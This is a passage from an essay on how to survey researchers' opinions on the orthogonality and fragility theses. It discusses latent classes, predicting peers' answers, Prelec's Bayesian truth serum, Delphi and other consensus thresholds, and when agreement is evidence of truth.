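The method will produce classes even when opinions vary smoothly, much as a teacher can sort pupils into "tall" and "short". Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used a related method in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* to look for clusters of opinion among researchers who work on language processing. The strongest pattern, which they named "scaling maximalism", accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in answers, and the top four together for about 26%. They concluded that people could not be split cleanly into optimists and pessimists about language models. A surveyor who reports classes of opinion on orthogonality should therefore also show how well those classes predict individual answers.

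### Asking people what others think

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many others in the field would agree with each statement. They analysed answers only from people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 5% of those who qualified responded.

| Statement (shortened) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
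| Scaling up existing techniques could solve any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Models trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

The researchers correctly predicted that they were divided about whether language models could understand language, but they were badly wrong about scaling. Those who were completely confident in their predictions were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

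Some of these gaps may come from the sample. Over half of the respondents lived in the United States and many found the survey through Twitter, so a few predictions could have been accurate for the field as a whole but not for this sample. Respondents also chose from five ranges, which Michael and colleagues converted to their midpoints, so even a perfect guess could appear to be off by ten points. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the 30-point gap on scaling.

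AI Impacts has asked AI researchers less precise questions of this kind. Grace and colleagues report that 671 people in the 2023 survey said how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Of these, 10% said "a lot", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much". On another question, about 55% of respondents said that misunderstandings of AI research accounted for people's concerns about future AI risks at least "to a large extent". This seems hard to reconcile with the 54% who rated Russell's problem at least very important, though many respondents were probably thinking of the general public's concerns.

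Neither question produces a prediction that can be compared with the true figure. A surveyor could easily add such a prediction to the items on orthogonality and fragility. *A Polarized Discourse* had people divide ten imaginary Australians among five answers, and respondents could divide ten imaginary machine learning authors the same way. If most researchers accepted item 1 but expected most of their colleagues to reject it, that would help explain why so few discuss it.

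### The Bayesian truth serum

Predictions can also encourage honesty. A researcher at an AI company might hide an opinion that would embarrass their employer, and nobody can check an answer about orthogonality against the facts. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a scoring rule for such cases. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted:

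score = log₂(actual share / average predicted share)

In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), 50% of people choose an answer. If people had predicted that 25% would choose it, the answer's score would be +1. If they had predicted 75%, its score would be about −0.58. People can also earn points for predicting accurately.

Suppose 100 philosophers say whether item 3 is more likely true than false. Thirty say yes, and they predict that 25% of the group will say yes. The other 70 say no, and they predict that 12% will say yes. The rule uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which is about 15% for "yes" and 84% for "no". "Yes" scores log₂(30/15) = +1, and "no" scores log₂(70/84), or about −0.26.

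The minority does better here, but the rule doesn't reward people just for being in the minority. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. A philosopher who accepts item 3 has reason to think that the group will underestimate support for it, so her best answer is an honest "yes", even if she knows that most of her colleagues will say no.

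The rule depends on strong assumptions, which *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists. One is that the group is large and its members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Alignment researchers and conference authors probably don't share those beliefs, so each group would need separate scoring. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the method also works only for questions with fixed categories, so it can't score item 7's percentages.

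*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the reward for honesty shrinks when everyone already knows how common each answer is, and when people give the same answer for different reasons. If a survey on orthogonality were widely reported, the first problem could arise the next time it ran. The second already exists, because a Kantian and someone who thinks evolution ties intelligence to values might both reject item 1 but share very few other opinions.

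Some researchers go further and treat the surprisingly popular answer as most likely to be true. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that, unlike a prediction market, this method never requires anyone to learn the truth, so people could apply it even to moral questions. It works well when informed people know others are misinformed. For instance, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know better expect many others to get it wrong.

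Choosing the surprisingly popular answer is less convincing for open questions in a changing field. In Michael and colleagues' survey, that answer was that scaling would not be enough. Respondents expected 53% to hold this opinion, but 83% did. Language models have since improved greatly, partly through more computing power, so it is far from obvious that the opinion was right.

### How other fields define consensus

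The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly asks panels of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy, and how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 10. It publishes the results both as plain percentages and weighted by confidence, and sets no fixed threshold for consensus. Weighting can reverse a result. For example, if six people accept item 3 with a confidence of 3 and four reject it with a confidence of 8, plain acceptance is 60% but weighted acceptance is 36%. Weighting would be an improvement only if confident people were more often right. For orthogonality, short written comments like the panel's would be more useful than weighting, because they show how each respondent understood the statement.

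Climate researchers have counted papers instead of people. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reported on 11,944 abstracts. About two thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming, and 97% of the rest said that they were. The 97% is a finding, not a threshold they set in advance. Counting papers would work badly for orthogonality. Climate scientists routinely rely on human-caused warming in papers about something else, but most papers that mention the orthogonality thesis are about AI risk. Philosophers also have little reason to publish a paper agreeing with a claim they find obvious.

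In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again over several rounds. No standard threshold defines consensus, but a 2014 review by Diamond and colleagues found that studies defining it by percentage agreement typically required about 75%. Delphi suits partly conceptual claims better than the other methods do, because participants can point out ambiguous statements and the organisers can rewrite them. But people may move towards the majority because they are tired or deferential. The organisers should therefore publish the results of both the first and last rounds, and record whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because the statements were reworded.

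The most ambitious proposal comes from Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University. He has argued that a scientific claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of a large and diverse community of relevant scientists accept it without hedging. To measure agreement, Vickers and colleagues built a network of local coordinators who email scientists at their own institutions a single statement with five answer options. In 2023 they asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 (34%) replied.

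That is more than twice AI Impacts' response rate, and an invitation from a colleague might work as well for AI researchers. But a ten-second survey suits a statement everyone understands, and item 1 needs at least two definitions first. The threshold is also very hard to reach without assumptions about people who don't reply. If 34% reply and 95% of them agree, agreement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 32% to 98%.

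The same result can count as consensus by one field's standard but not by another's. For example, 86% of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important, which would exceed a typical Delphi threshold but fall short of Vickers's 95%.

### Agreement and truth

Agreement is good evidence when people are fairly reliable and reach their opinions independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 copied their answer from the same book, and the book had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Researchers who accept orthogonality because they read Bostrom are somewhere in between, since many will have checked the argument themselves.

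How to interpret agreement also depends on the item. Item 1 is partly a matter of definition, so near-unanimity would be strong evidence that nothing in the narrow meaning of "intelligence" rules out bad goals, but little evidence about the goals of systems that companies train. Disagreement would also be ambiguous, since some people may be using a different concept of intelligence despite the definitions.

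Item 7 is different because respondents judge a future by the values they hold now. Each answer is direct evidence about one person's values, although people can misjudge how they would feel about a future of endless repetition. If 90% of machine learning authors said that such a future had lost nearly everything, the result would be informative even if they had no special expertise. But it would describe their values, and the fragility thesis is about what people in general care about. For this item, a sample of the public would be at least as relevant as a sample of experts.
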